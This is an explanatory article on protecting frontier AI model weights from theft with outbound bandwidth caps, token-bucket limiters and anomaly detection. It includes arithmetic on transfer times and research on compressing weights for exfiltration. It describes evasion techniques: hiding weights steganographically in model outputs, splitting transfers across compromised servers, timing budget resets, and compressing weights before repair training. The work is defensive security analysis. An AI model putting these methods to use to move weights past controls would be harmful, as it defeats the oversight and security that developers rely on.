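# Outbound bandwidth caps and learned anomaly detection as defences against the theft of AI model weights

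## Why stealing model weights means moving a very large file

Outbound bandwidth caps and learned anomaly detection are two ways to stop a thief from copying an AI model out of the data centre that runs it. A cap limits how much data can leave in a given time. An anomaly detector compares outgoing traffic with past traffic and raises an alarm when it looks unusual. Both ideas originated outside AI, but they have drawn new attention because a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) can take up terabytes, and a file that large takes a while to move.

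### What weights are and where they sit

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them using an enormous amount of text until the output is good. After that, the weights stay fixed and hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware to do the arithmetic can run the model.

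Training a model costs far more than running it, which is a large part of the reason to steal its weights. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a model of that period cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief would also need the model's architecture, the plan of how its layers fit together, but that is far less information, many employees know it, and an expert might infer it from the weights.

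The company that built a model also can't refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse or close accounts when a stolen copy runs on somebody else's machines. A rival government would have the further motive of erasing a competitor's lead. The Reuters journalist Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, described letters that the US congressman Ro Khanna sent to five AI companies in autumn 2026. Khanna warned that China could wipe out the American lead at a single click by stealing an advanced model's weights. The arithmetic below shows why it is doubtful that the theft could happen that quickly.

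Alper wrote that few thefts of model weights are known. RAND counted one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irretrievably. This is only mildly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the great majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

Companies keep model weights in several places. They store copies as saved files and backups. The training cluster, the thousands of linked processors that produce the weights, holds them in memory while it works, and researchers load them again for experiments. Inference servers are machines that hold the weights and run the model to answer requests from the company's own staff or paying customers. Some companies also let another organisation run the model on its own premises, which puts a copy in a building they do not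 control.

Of all these places, the inference server is the hardest to seal. A company can disconnect a storage vault from the internet. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) point out in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* that a public inference server has to send answers out, so its owner can monitor and slow the output but cannot shut it off. ("Exfiltration" means smuggling data out.) Data leaving a protected network or facility is called egress, and large AI services produce a great deal of it. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that the traffic in and out of a provider's data centres is often hundreds of gigabytes a day.

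### The size of the file

AI companies often keep the size of their best models to themselves, so any calculation has to start from an assumption. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assumed a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, which for this purpose is another word for weights, at half precision. Half precision means that each number takes up 16 bits, or 2 bytes. So:

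1.8 × 10¹² parameters × 2 bytes = 3.6 × 10¹² bytes, or 3.6 terabytes (TB)

3.6 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits = 2.88 × 10¹³ bits

The worked examples from here on use this 3.6 TB model. Brown and colleagues chose its size to resemble GPT-4, whose architecture OpenAI kept closed. The 1.8 trillion parameter count comes from a report by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, details of which leaked in July 2023, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023). It is an educated guess about a model that is now old, but the scale is still current. Meta's Muse Spark Open, which NVIDIA's *GB300 NVL72* page lists as an October 2026 release, has 816 billion parameters and would take up about 1.6 TB at the same precision. A thief might also compress the weights before sending them, so the transfer could be smaller than 3.6 TB.

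Most things that hackers steal are tiny compared with model weights. Brown and colleagues estimate that ten pages of English text take up 240,000 bits, which makes a one-page email about 3 kilobytes. In the table, the mailbox holds 50,000 such emails without attachments, and the program has ten million lines of 40 characters each. The last column gives the time needed to send each item at 100 million bits per second.

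| What the thief takes | Size | Time to send |
|---|---|---|
| A 16-character password | 16 bytes | under a millisecond |
| Ten pages of text | 30 kilobytes | under a hundredth of a second |
| 50,000 one-page emails | 150 megabytes | 12 seconds |
| Ten million lines of source code | 400 megabytes | 32 seconds |
| The 3.6 TB model | 3.6 terabytes | 80 hours |

At this speed, a thief could probably finish copying a mailbox or a codebase before anyone looks at a log, but copying the weights would keep the connection busy for more than three days. At a hundredth of that speed, the source code would still take less than an hour, while the weights would take most of a year. *Activating ASL3 protections*, the May 2025 announcement of tighter safeguards by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, likewise argues that the size of the weights helps the defender when outbound traffic is limited.

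A bandwidth limit helps protect model weights because they are large, but it doesn't protect small secrets such as an encryption key or a customer's private prompt. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that a leak slow enough to make bulk theft of weights impractical can still let small secrets out.

### The thief who is already inside

Brown and colleagues assume a patient, well-resourced attacker that already controls an inference server and can read the unencrypted weights there. Their scenario doesn't cover how the attacker got in. The attacker still has to send the weights out over the server's network connection before anyone notices. Because the defender checks that outgoing traffic has the expected format, the attacker must hide the weights in the answers that the model sends to accounts the attacker controls. Brown and colleagues also assume that part of a model is worth far less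 than the whole, so a defender who interrupts the transfer halfway has largely prevented the theft.

Both defences assume that an intruder has already broken in, and RAND gives a good reason for starting there. It wrote in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Less capable intruders can also get surprisingly far. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* recounts how, in July 2026, three security researchers in India used AI models from Anthropic to reach the ChatGPT accounts of some OpenAI users in under three days. The episode is no evidence that anyone could have reached the model weights. But both defences reflect the same thinking as the advice of one of the researchers, to "assume everyone can hack you" and build accordingly.

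The scenario leaves out two other ways to get hold of a model. One is to carry it out of the building on an ordinary hard drive, which can hold 3.6 TB. A limit on network traffic can't prevent this. The experts RAND consulted broadly agreed that insiders are a serious risk, and American senators have also raised the issue. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) quotes a letter asking Amazon how it vets and monitors staff in privileged roles, and how many of its employees with access to weights are Chinese nationals.

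The other way to copy a model is to send it many questions and train a new model on the replies, a technique known as distillation. No weights leave the server. The imitator receives the same kind of data as ordinary customers, so a bandwidth cap high enough for them is high enough for the imitator. The copy usually performs well below the original, according to Brown and colleagues. Distillation nonetheless has the longer public record. Alper notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases by Chinese firms, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress in AI to capabilities extracted from American models. Bandwidth caps and traffic detectors address theft of the weights themselves, which has been publicly reported less often but would give the thief the original model.

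### Counting the data or judging it

An egress cap is an enforced limit on how many bits can leave across a boundary in a given time. The equipment at the boundary counts bits without interpreting them, so customer answers, software logs and stolen weights all draw on the same allowance. When it runs out, traffic waits or stops. With a low enough limit, transferring the 3.6 TB model out takes weeks or months. This gives the defender time to find the intruder, and newer models may have overtaken the stolen one by the time the transfer finishes. Brown and colleagues call strict upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective defences available.

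A learned anomaly detector is a statistical model, fitted to past activity, that scores new activity by how unusual it is. Depending on the design, it may use the volume, destination, timing or content of traffic, and above some score it alerts a person or blocks the connection. Inference servers seem well suited to this because, as Brown and colleagues observe, they do one job and their output has a consistent format, so unusual activity should be noticeable. But Brown and colleagues also note that the resources a model uses vary a great deal from one request to the next, which could hide a theft. Detectors also wrongly flag some harmless events, and on a busy service even a small false-positive rate (the share of harmless events flagged) can mean many alarms.

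Companies can combine bandwidth caps with anomaly detection, and the two are easy to confuse. Anthropic says it limits the rate of outbound traffic, and that its security systems can also block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. The second measure is a form of detection, even though it relies on traffic volume, because it blocks only suspicious traffic, while a strict cap applies to every transfer.

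The difference matters most when the thief uses steganography, the practice of hiding data inside messages that look ordinary. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a digital image, in which each pixel is a set of numbers for its colours. Changing the last binary digit of each number alters the picture too little for the eye to see, but a recipient who knows the rule can read those digits as a message. Text can also carry hidden data. A language model often has several plausible next words to choose from, and an attacker who controls the server can use the choice to encode a bit or two of the stolen file while the answer still looks normal to the reader.

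Hiding data this way makes the transfer much larger. An uncompressed image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with three colour numbers per pixel, can hide about 3.1 million bits, one in the last binary digit of each number, so the 3.6 TB model would need about nine million such images. For text, Brown and colleagues estimate that about 5 hidden bits per word is the best achievable, so the model would need 5.8 trillion words. A detector that looks for strange content may find none in any single message, but a bandwidth cap still counts each message's full size, including the disguise. However, the cap cannot alert the defender that a theft is under way.

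### Who the thief might be

How much protection is enough depends on the attacker. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their skill and resources, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class that a system at each level can probably stop:

- **SL1:** amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and those who attack at random.
- **SL2:** professionals who are looking for an easy opportunity and put in moderate effort.
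- **SL3:** criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorist groups and disgruntled employees.
- **SL4:** most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, of the kind that the top nations can mount more than a hundred times a year.
- **SL5:** most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. RAND's wording is cautious here: one could "plausibly" claim that such a system would hold.

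Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND adds automated anomaly detection at SL3 and hardware-enforced limits on output at SL4, and it judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The levels are a rough scale based on expert opinion, and the experts agreed much less about the top than about the bottom.

Some of RAND's interviewees thought rate limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and ruinous to legitimate use. Judging between those views, and between caps and detectors, requires knowing what each defence guarantees against a thief who knows about it, and what conditions in the network, hardware and traffic that guarantee depends on. It also requires knowing how much each defence delays research and slows service, and how many hours a company spends on false alarms.

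## How a hard bandwidth cap works and what it guarantees

To set an egress cap, a company chooses a boundary, a period and the number of bits that may leave in that period. The limit applies regardless of who sends the data or where it is going. The cap is "hard" if it blocks traffic above the limit, rather than only logging it or billing for it.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing model outputs, points out that if only 10 GB leave a data centre, a thief can't have stolen more than 10 GB of anything. This holds even if nobody knows how the thief works, but the limiter has to count everything that leaves, including the addresses and other labels that packets carry along with their contents. The guarantee also covers only the number of bits. A thief needs only enough bits to rebuild a useful model after compression, and this number, the model's effective size, may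 be much smaller than the size of the original file.

Several common controls resemble a cap but don't give this guarantee. For example, an AI company typically limits how much each customer can request through its API, the interface that lets other software use the model. These limits apply to each account separately, and a thief can open many accounts. Brown and colleagues allow their attacker up to 200,000 accounts a day before the company would easily notice. The software that enforces the limits may also run on machines the thief already controls.

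Companies can also restrict where data goes by giving a firewall a list of permitted addresses. This stops a server from contacting a machine that isn't on the list, but a public service has to answer its customers wherever they are, and the thief may be one of them. The list also doesn't limit how much data a permitted address can receive.

When high volume triggers an alert, data keeps flowing until a person or another system intervenes. Over a fast connection, the theft may be complete by then.

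Rinberg and colleagues use the term "egress limiting" more broadly, to include monitoring and enforced message formats as well as rate limits. They also recommend a "one-in-one-out" rule, under which every message that leaves an inference server must match a request that came in. The rule prevents a compromised server from starting a transfer unprompted, but on its own it doesn't limit the length of each answer.

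### Rates, budgets and bursts

The shortest possible time for a theft is the size of the file divided by the permitted rate. The 3.6 TB model is 2.88 × 10¹³ bits, so at 10 Gbit/s (10 billion bits per second):

2.88 × 10¹³ bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 2,880 seconds = 48 minutes

Each tenfold cut in the rate makes the transfer ten times longer.

| Rate limit | Most that can leave in a day | Time to move the 3.6 TB model |
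|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 108 TB | 48 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 10.8 TB | 8 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 1.08 TB | 3.3 days |
| 10 Mbit/s | 108 GB | 33 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 10.8 GB | 333 days |

These times assume that the thief uses the whole allowance and sends only uncompressed weights. Sharing the connection with customers or disguising the data would slow the theft, and compression would speed it up.

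A rate limit applies at every moment, while a budget limits only the total over a longer period. At a steady 100 Mbit/s, 1.08 TB can leave in a day. With a daily budget of 1.08 TB on a 10 Gbit/s connection, the same amount could leave in under 15 minutes. If the budget resets at midnight, a thief who starts at 11.45 pm can use up one day's allowance before midnight and the next day's straight afterwards. The thief would then have the whole 3.6 TB model in a little over 48 hours, compared with 80 hours under the steady limit.

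A budget that never resets gives a much stronger guarantee than a rate limit, which only delays a thief. Suppose a company lets no more than 1 TB ever leave the building that holds a model. If the model's effective size is larger than 1 TB, a thief can't finish copying it, however long they wait.

Network engineers often want a compromise between a strict rate and a loose budget, because real traffic comes in bursts. The usual tool is the token bucket. (Its tokens are permits to send data and have nothing to do with the tokens of a language model.) It works like this:

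1. The limiter keeps a counter, the bucket, that can hold at most *b* tokens. Each token is permission to send one bit.
2. Every second, the limiter adds *r* tokens. If the bucket is full, it throws the extra ones away.
3. When a packet of *n* bits arrives, the limiter checks whether the bucket holds at least *n* tokens.
4. If it does, the packet leaves and the limiter removes *n* tokens. If it doesn't, the packet waits for more tokens, or the limiter discards it.

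The bucket holds at most *b* tokens at the start of any *t*-second period and gains at most *rt* more during it. Each bit that leaves uses one token, so at most *b* + *rt* bits can leave in that period. Stealing a file of *M* bits, where *M* is larger than *b*, therefore takes at least (*M* − *b*) ÷ *r* seconds.

For example, let *r* be 100 Mbit/s and let *b* be 60 billion bits, which is ten minutes' worth of tokens. After a quiet spell, the service can send 7.5 GB in about six seconds over a 10 Gbit/s connection. This burst reduces the minimum time for stealing the 3.6 TB model from 80 hours to 79 hours and 50 minutes. But if *b* is as large as the model, all the weights can leave in a single burst. Rinberg (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, suggests using the token bucket to absorb spikes in customer traffic while still keeping a firm limit on the daily total.

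### Where to put the limiter

The easiest place to put a limiter is in software on the inference server, where engineers can adjust it in seconds. But the cap is meant for cases where an intruder has full control of the server, and that intruder can adjust the limiter too.

Limits on individual servers add up. Rinberg imagines an adversary that compromises 10,000 servers and sends a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. Even if each server were held to 1 Mbit/s, together they could send 10 Gbit/s, enough to send the whole 3.6 TB model in 48 minutes. The limit therefore has to apply to the combined traffic at a chokepoint, a single controlled crossing that all outbound traffic must pass through.

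A separate network device at the chokepoint is harder to tamper with, because an intruder who controls the inference servers doesn't automatically control the device. The device can run a token bucket or keep a running total for the day or for the model's lifetime. The limiter is also simple enough for people to check thoroughly. Rinberg estimates that it needs fewer than 200 lines of code. But the device usually has an administrator login, and anyone who steals the password can raise the limit. A flaw in the device's software could also let an intruder raise it.

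The company can also build the limit into the physical link, using a cable and connecting hardware that can't carry data any faster. An intruder can't change that remotely, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft standard for RAND's top level, calls for a hardware-enforced limit. But a slow link keeps no record of past traffic, so it can't enforce a daily budget or permit a burst after a quiet hour. The company has to choose a speed that can handle the busiest moments, which leaves spare capacity for a thief at other times. It makes sense to use both, so that the device enforces the tighter limit and the link sets an upper bound if the device fails.

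### The argument for upload limits

Ryan Greenblatt argued for protecting weights this way in February 2024, in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He hoped that a company could set a total limit so low that attackers couldn't get the weights out even with complete control of the inference servers, while customers still used the model as normal. For this to work, all outbound traffic has to pass through the chokepoint, the limiter has to keep working even if the servers are compromised, and the legitimate output can't be much larger than the weights.

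Whether everything passes the chokepoint depends largely on how the data centre is built. Weights can leave either physically or over the internet connection, so with perfect physical security only the connection remains (Karvonen, 2024, *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*). Greenblatt sketched a building with thick concrete walls, a single entrance for people, power and data cables, and a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Once training began, only staff could leave, after guards had searched and scanned them. Staff would work in groups of five and watch one another.

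Greenblatt accepted that someone might still drill through a wall or smuggle out a storage device, but thought that forcing thieves to resort to such methods would be a big win. An attacker could also encode data in the pauses between packets, which adds nothing to the bits that the limiter counts. Greenblatt expected that engineers could keep such leaks negligible, though possibly only if the computers that operate the cable remain secure.

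Greenblatt proposed several independent monitors to help the limiter survive an attack. Physical splitters on the fibre-optic cable would give each monitor its own copy of the signal. Some monitors could be made by an unusual process, in case an enemy had planted a flaw in standard chips, and they could show their counts on an attached display instead of connecting to the internet. Even if all the monitoring failed, the outbound cable would be too slow to carry the weights quickly. Greenblatt, who said he was no security expert, thought that a highly committed civilian organisation could probably build this and that it would withstand all but extreme attacks.

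He based his argument about legitimate output on how companies spend money. If a company's best model processed vastly more text in use than in training, the company would probably do better to spend more on training a better one. So he expected a top model to process at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens in use as in training, and perhaps far fewer. He combined this with the Chinchilla scaling rule, a rule of thumb for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing, under which training takes about 20 tokens per parameter.

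At the upper end, that would be 100 × 20 = 2,000 tokens per parameter. At about 2 bytes per token and 2 per parameter, the text would be 2,000 times the size of the model. But Greenblatt expected most of those tokens to be in prompts, which the customer already has, and intermediate reasoning often doesn't have to be sent out either. He concluded that lifetime output would probably be at most a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten) larger than the model, and thought the number of output tokens might be similar to the number of parameters, or smaller. He called the ratio of output to model size the main source of uncertainty in the proposal.

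He also did the calculation for GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, and guessed that its weights would take up 100 TB. If it wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the world's 8 billion people, it would produce 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens. He hoped that compression could shrink each token to a tenth of a bit, so all the books would take up 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights. The result depends heavily on the compression rate. At 2 bytes per token, the books would take up 1,600 TB, 16 times the size of the weights. At 1 bit per token, they would be the same size as the weights. Small-scale experiments by Fabien Roger achieved less than 1 bit per token.

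Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that his scheme would cheaply force attackers to get past the building's physical security, and about a 60% chance that compressing outputs and restricting uploads would at least be a useful defence, even without strong guarantees. He also noted that intruders could instead run the model inside the data centre, which no cap on outbound data would prevent.

Commenters on the proposal questioned whether popular services could keep their output low enough. One imagined a leak of 128 bytes in every user session. At 10 million sessions a month, a 0.64 TB model would take more than 40 years to leak, but at a billion a month it would take about five months. Greenblatt replied that the method only made sense if total output was comparable to the size of the weights, which he thought reasonably likely for a company's most capable model. If he is right, a lifetime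 budget could stop the leak before it was complete, regardless of the number of sessions.

Another reader worried that the company's own staff might generate a lot of outbound data by running large automated tests or downloading server logs to their workstations. Greenblatt agreed that employees could account for much of the output. He suggested putting the computers they use for heavy work in a neighbouring data centre with its own upload limit, so that bulk data could move between the two centres without reaching the outside world.

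He later became somewhat less optimistic, because companies had started to release smaller models that use more computation for each answer. He guessed, with very low confidence, that OpenAI's o1-mini had around 100 billion parameters. He added that the shift mattered less than it might seem, because users typically don't need to receive the long reasoning that such models produce.

### How much text a large service sends

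Brown and colleagues supply numbers for testing whether legitimate output really is comparable to the weights. They assume 100 million daily users, each of whom receives ten pages of text, or 240,000 bits:

100,000,000 users × 240,000 bits = 2.4 × 10¹³ bits = 3 TB a day

That is 83% of the 3.6 TB model every day, or about 1,100 TB a year, which is 300 times the size of the weights. This is within "a few orders of magnitude", but it rules out the strongest version of the scheme unless compression is extraordinarily good. A lifetime budget equal to the size of the weights would run out on the second day.

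A single cap over the entire service would have to allow at least 3 TB of outbound traffic a day. A thief who took over all that capacity could copy the model out in 29 hours. The cap would also need headroom for busy periods. If the company set it at twice the average traffic, 3 TB a day would be spare, and the thief could finish in the same 29 hours without displacing any customers' answers.

The assumption of ten pages per user is rather generous. It implies 500 billion words a day, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2024 that his company generated about 100 billion. At 6 bytes per word, Altman's figure comes to 600 GB a day, which would increase the minimum time needed to steal the weights to six days. Use of these services has grown since then, though.

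Rinberg estimated that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model also takes up about 1 TB, so a cap alone would delay theft by roughly one day. His calculation seems to contain an error. He started from a trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and converted this to 500 GB at 2 bytes per token, when it should be 2 TB. He also assumed that half of the tokens are output and that OpenAI produces four times as many as OpenRouter, which would bring the corrected total to 4 TB. But he thought half was probably too high. If only a tenth of the tokens are output, the total is 0.8 TB.

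A reader of Rinberg's post suggested a tenth and applied it to Google, which was processing about a quadrillion (10¹⁵) tokens a month in July 2025. That gives 7 TB of output a day, or 700 GB for each data centre if Google has ten. Allowing for growth, the reader estimated 1 to 10 TB per data centre per day in 2026, and the same range for the size of the weights. Rinberg largely agreed. These estimates are rough and lump together many models of different sizes, but they suggest that the text a big service sends in a day is about as large as one of its best models, to within a factor of ten.

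Anthropic seems to have found that a limit can't start out very tight. In May 2025 it described its bandwidth controls as preliminary and said it expected to lower the limits "over time" until undetected theft became very difficult.

Another of Rinberg's readers objected that someone would surely notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. Rinberg agreed, and said that a thief would probably corrupt only part of the traffic. A thief who used a tenth of the 3 TB daily allowance, for example, would need 12 days to move the 3.6 TB model. Greenblatt had similarly argued that attackers would have to fake many requests or tamper with real answers for a long time to use a large share of the allowance. The cap still matters because it sets the total from which the thief takes a share.

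Splitting the traffic can also help. Suppose ten sites each hold a copy of the model and serve a tenth of the users, with a separate cap of 300 GB a day. A thief who has broken into one site needs at least 12 days to copy the weights, but one who has broken into all ten can take a different tenth from each and finish in 29 hours, as before. Splitting therefore helps only if the sites are separate enough that breaking into one doesn't give access to the others, and it creates more places to guard.

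Serving fewer people is a more dependable way to slow the theft. With a million users instead of 100 million, the model produces 30 GB of text a day, and with a cap at that level the theft would take 120 days. With 10,000 users, it produces 0.3 GB a day, and the theft would take about 33 years. A cap is therefore much more effective for a model that a company is still testing internally, or has released only to selected customers, than for one open to the public.

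### Small models, images and video

Small models are harder to protect because their weights are smaller and they are used heavily. Greenblatt acknowledged that his argument applied to a company's best model and could fail for cheaper ones, which companies design to produce huge amounts of text. At 2 bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters is 200 GB. If it served the same 100 million users, a thief who used the full 3 TB a day could send it out in 1.6 hours.

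An extreme case is the LoRA, a small set of extra weights that adapts an existing model to a special purpose. A company might run a public model on its own premises and want to protect only its private LoRA, which Rinberg says can easily be as small as 10 to 200 MB. He estimated from the habits of about 20 colleagues that a team using AI sends out roughly 0.7 GB a day. At that rate, an attacker could send out the LoRA in 20 minutes to 7 hours, so a cap that let the team work normally would do little to protect it.

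An attacker might also use the company's own processors to train a small imitation of the large model, then send out only the imitation. Greenblatt thought this would be very hard to hide because it would occupy many processors for some time.

Images, sound and video cause the opposite problem, because they greatly increase legitimate traffic while the model stays the same size. Brown and colleagues estimated the daily output per user for several kinds of service. The table applies their figures to 100 million users and assumes a cap equal to average traffic. Each row includes everything in the rows above it, and the service with video is hypothetical.

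| What each user receives daily | Bits per user | Total per day | Time to move the 3.6 TB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 240,000 | 3 TB | 29 hours |
| One image | 12.2 million | 153 TB | 34 minutes |
| 30 minutes of speech | 243 million | about 3,000 TB | under 2 minutes |
| 30 minutes of video | 9.24 billion | about 116,000 TB | under 3 seconds |

A single image per user cuts the minimum time needed to steal the weights from more than a day to about half an hour. With speech or video, a cap over the whole service would hardly slow a thief down.

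Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the servers that hold the language model from those that generate images or speech. The language model would send a short written instruction across a tightly capped link, and a separate generator on the other side would produce the image or speech. The cap on the language model then has to allow only for text. This works when the valuable weights belong to the language model. If the model that needs protection generates images itself, its cap has to be high enough to let them through.

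## How far weights can be compressed before they are moved

At 100 Mbit/s, the uncompressed 3.6 TB model takes 80 hours to send. If the thief compresses it by a factor of 16, it shrinks to 225 GB and takes 5 hours. To restore the 80 hours, the company would have to lower the cap by the same factor, to about 6 Mbit/s. A lifetime budget of 1 TB would not prevent the theft, because the whole compressed model fits within it.

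### Why a thief can compress further than the owner

Ordinary file compression, which restores every bit, saves little. A common 16-bit format uses one bit for a weight's sign, eight for its exponent (its rough magnitude) and seven for the finer digits. *Unweight* (Nikulin, 2026) reports that in trained models the exponent carries only about 2.6 bits of information, while the other eight bits hardly compress at all. That leaves about 10.6 of the 16 bits, so 3.6 TB of weights would shrink to about 2.4 TB.

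Quantisation saves much more by rounding the weights to coarser values. Companies do this themselves because smaller weights need less memory and let the model run faster. Brown and colleagues note that companies commonly serve models at a half or a quarter of their 16-bit size. At a quarter, or 4 bits per weight, the 3.6 TB model takes up 900 GB. *BiSCo-LLM* (2026) describes quantising to 2 bits or fewer as substantially more challenging than to 3 or 4.

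A thief can compress weights more heavily than a company that serves the model. The company needs the compressed model to answer well and quickly on every request, so it can't use a format that is slow to unpack or that damages the model so badly that it needs more training at full size. A thief only has to unpack the weights once, on their own machines, and can then train the damaged model until it recovers. The repaired weights can be as large as the originals, because they don't have to be moved out of the company.

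### What the experiments found

Brown and colleagues tested this on two small public models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, with about 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They replaced groups of weights with references to a shared list of typical groups, rebuilt the models from the references and trained them further. They then measured the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%, and their loss on web text, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better.

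| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller | MMLU score (%) | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5 | 3.28 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5 | 3.33 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4 | 4.27 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5 | 2.55 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5 | 2.81 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2 | 3.16 |
| Qwen2-7B | about 1.5 | 11 | 48.5 | 3.22 |

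(The row labels in the original paper appear to be the wrong way round, with "low compression" on the rows that have the fewest bits and the worst scores. This table goes by bits per weight.)

At 1.15 bits per weight, the smaller model lost only 1.6 points on MMLU. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, although 16 ÷ 1.15 is closer to 14. AQLM, a leading quantisation method designed for running models, scored 23.5 at the same size, which is no better than guessing.

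The repair took 1 billion tokens of training, about 0.01% of the 7 trillion used to train Qwen2. To test whether this training alone could have taught the model what it knew, Brown and colleagues also applied it to random weights, which scored 25.6. The repaired model's knowledge must therefore have survived in the compressed file.

MMLU may make the result look better than it is. The loss on web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69, so the probability the model assigned to the correct next token typically fell by about a third.

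The larger model did worse. At about 1.5 bits per weight it lost roughly half of its margin over random guessing, and at 3 bits the new method was no better than AQLM. But the larger model was repaired with only 50 million tokens, a twentieth of what the smaller model got. More training might have closed much of the gap, and the effect of the model's size can't be separated from that of the shorter repair.

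### The claim of 100-fold compression

Brown and colleagues claim that attackers could compress weights by 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs". An earlier workshop version by Brown and Mazeika, *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, claimed only up to 16 times. The higher figure is based on Llama-3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. The average squared difference between its original and rebuilt weights stayed low even at 0.1 bits per weight, or 160-fold compression. Brown and colleagues lacked the resources to fully evaluate this model, and they write only that such compression may be possible.

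A low error in the weights is weak evidence that the model still works. The error can be low simply because the weights themselves are small numbers. It would be more informative to compare it with the weights' variance, their average squared distance from the mean. Information theory sets a limit here. If the weights were independent draws from a bell curve, a file with *R* bits per weight could not get the squared error below the variance divided by 4ᴿ:

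- At 2 bits, at least 6% of the variance is lost.
- At 1 bit, at least 25% is lost.
- At 0.1 bits, at least 87% is lost.

Real weights aren't fully independent, so a compressor can sometimes beat this limit, but the available measurements don't suggest it can do so by much. *ShamAN-Q* (Mei, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that at one bit per weight the error is about 40 to 50% of the overall size of the weights. This is a squared error of 16 to 25%, which is at or a little below the limit. For Llama-3-70B to remain useful at 0.1 bits, its weights would need far more exploitable structure than this, or the repair would have to restore nearly all of the lost performance.

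The testing company Promptfoo covers the paper in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, but the entry, *Aggressive Compression Model Theft*, records no independent reproduction. Other compression research gives some indirect evidence. Mei and colleagues compressed an 8-billion-parameter model, and its average accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks was 49.7% at about 1 bit per weight, 44.7% at 0.8 and 41.0% at 0.55. *Learning Grouped Lattice Vector Quantizers for Low-Bit LLM Compression* (2025) includes a test of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 at 1 bit per weight, still ten times as many bits as the claim for Llama-3-70B requires.

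These methods keep the model in its compressed form, so their results may understate what a thief could recover. Mei and colleagues also used no more than about a million tokens of text, a thousandth of what Brown and colleagues used in their longer repair. PrismML's *Announcing 1-bit Bonsai* is more encouraging for a thief. It reports that the company's 1-bit model with 8 billion parameters performs competitively while taking up 12 to 14 times less memory than its peers. This is a company's claim about its own product, but the reduction is close to the 14-fold compression of Qwen2-1.5B.

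Short tests can also miss damage that appears in longer work. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) reports that a 3-bit version of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 scored 96.9% on a mathematics competition, against 97.7% for the original. But it solved only 63% as many tasks as the original on DeepSWE, a set of programming jobs that take about 150 steps each. Kim developed a better method that matched the original on both tests at 2.5 bits per weight, but at 2 bits it solved 33 programming tasks, against 44 for the original. The most compression achieved without a clear loss on these longer tasks is therefore about 6-fold. Kim made only limited adjustments after compression and suspects that fuller training could restore the 2-bit model's performance.

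### What is unknown for frontier models

None of these experiments used a model with more than 70 billion parameters, so any figure for the 3.6 TB model, which has 1.8 trillion, is an extrapolation. Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may be easier to compress. Part of their evidence is that the error falls as models get larger in Pythia, a family of public research models. But every Pythia model trained on the same amount of text, so the larger ones learned less per parameter and may have had more unused capacity.

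*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) separates the effect of model size from that of training length. It covers more than 1,500 compressed versions of models with up to 12 billion parameters, saved at different stages of training. In its fitted formula, ten times as many parameters reduce the damage from compression by a factor of about 1.7, while ten times as much training text increases it by a factor of about 3.4. Increasing both tenfold therefore roughly doubles the damage. Frontier models could be easier or harder to compress than the small ones, depending on how long they trained. The study didn't test repair, which worked on Qwen2-1.5B at 1.15 bits even though that model had trained on more than 4,600 tokens per parameter and should have been a difficult case.

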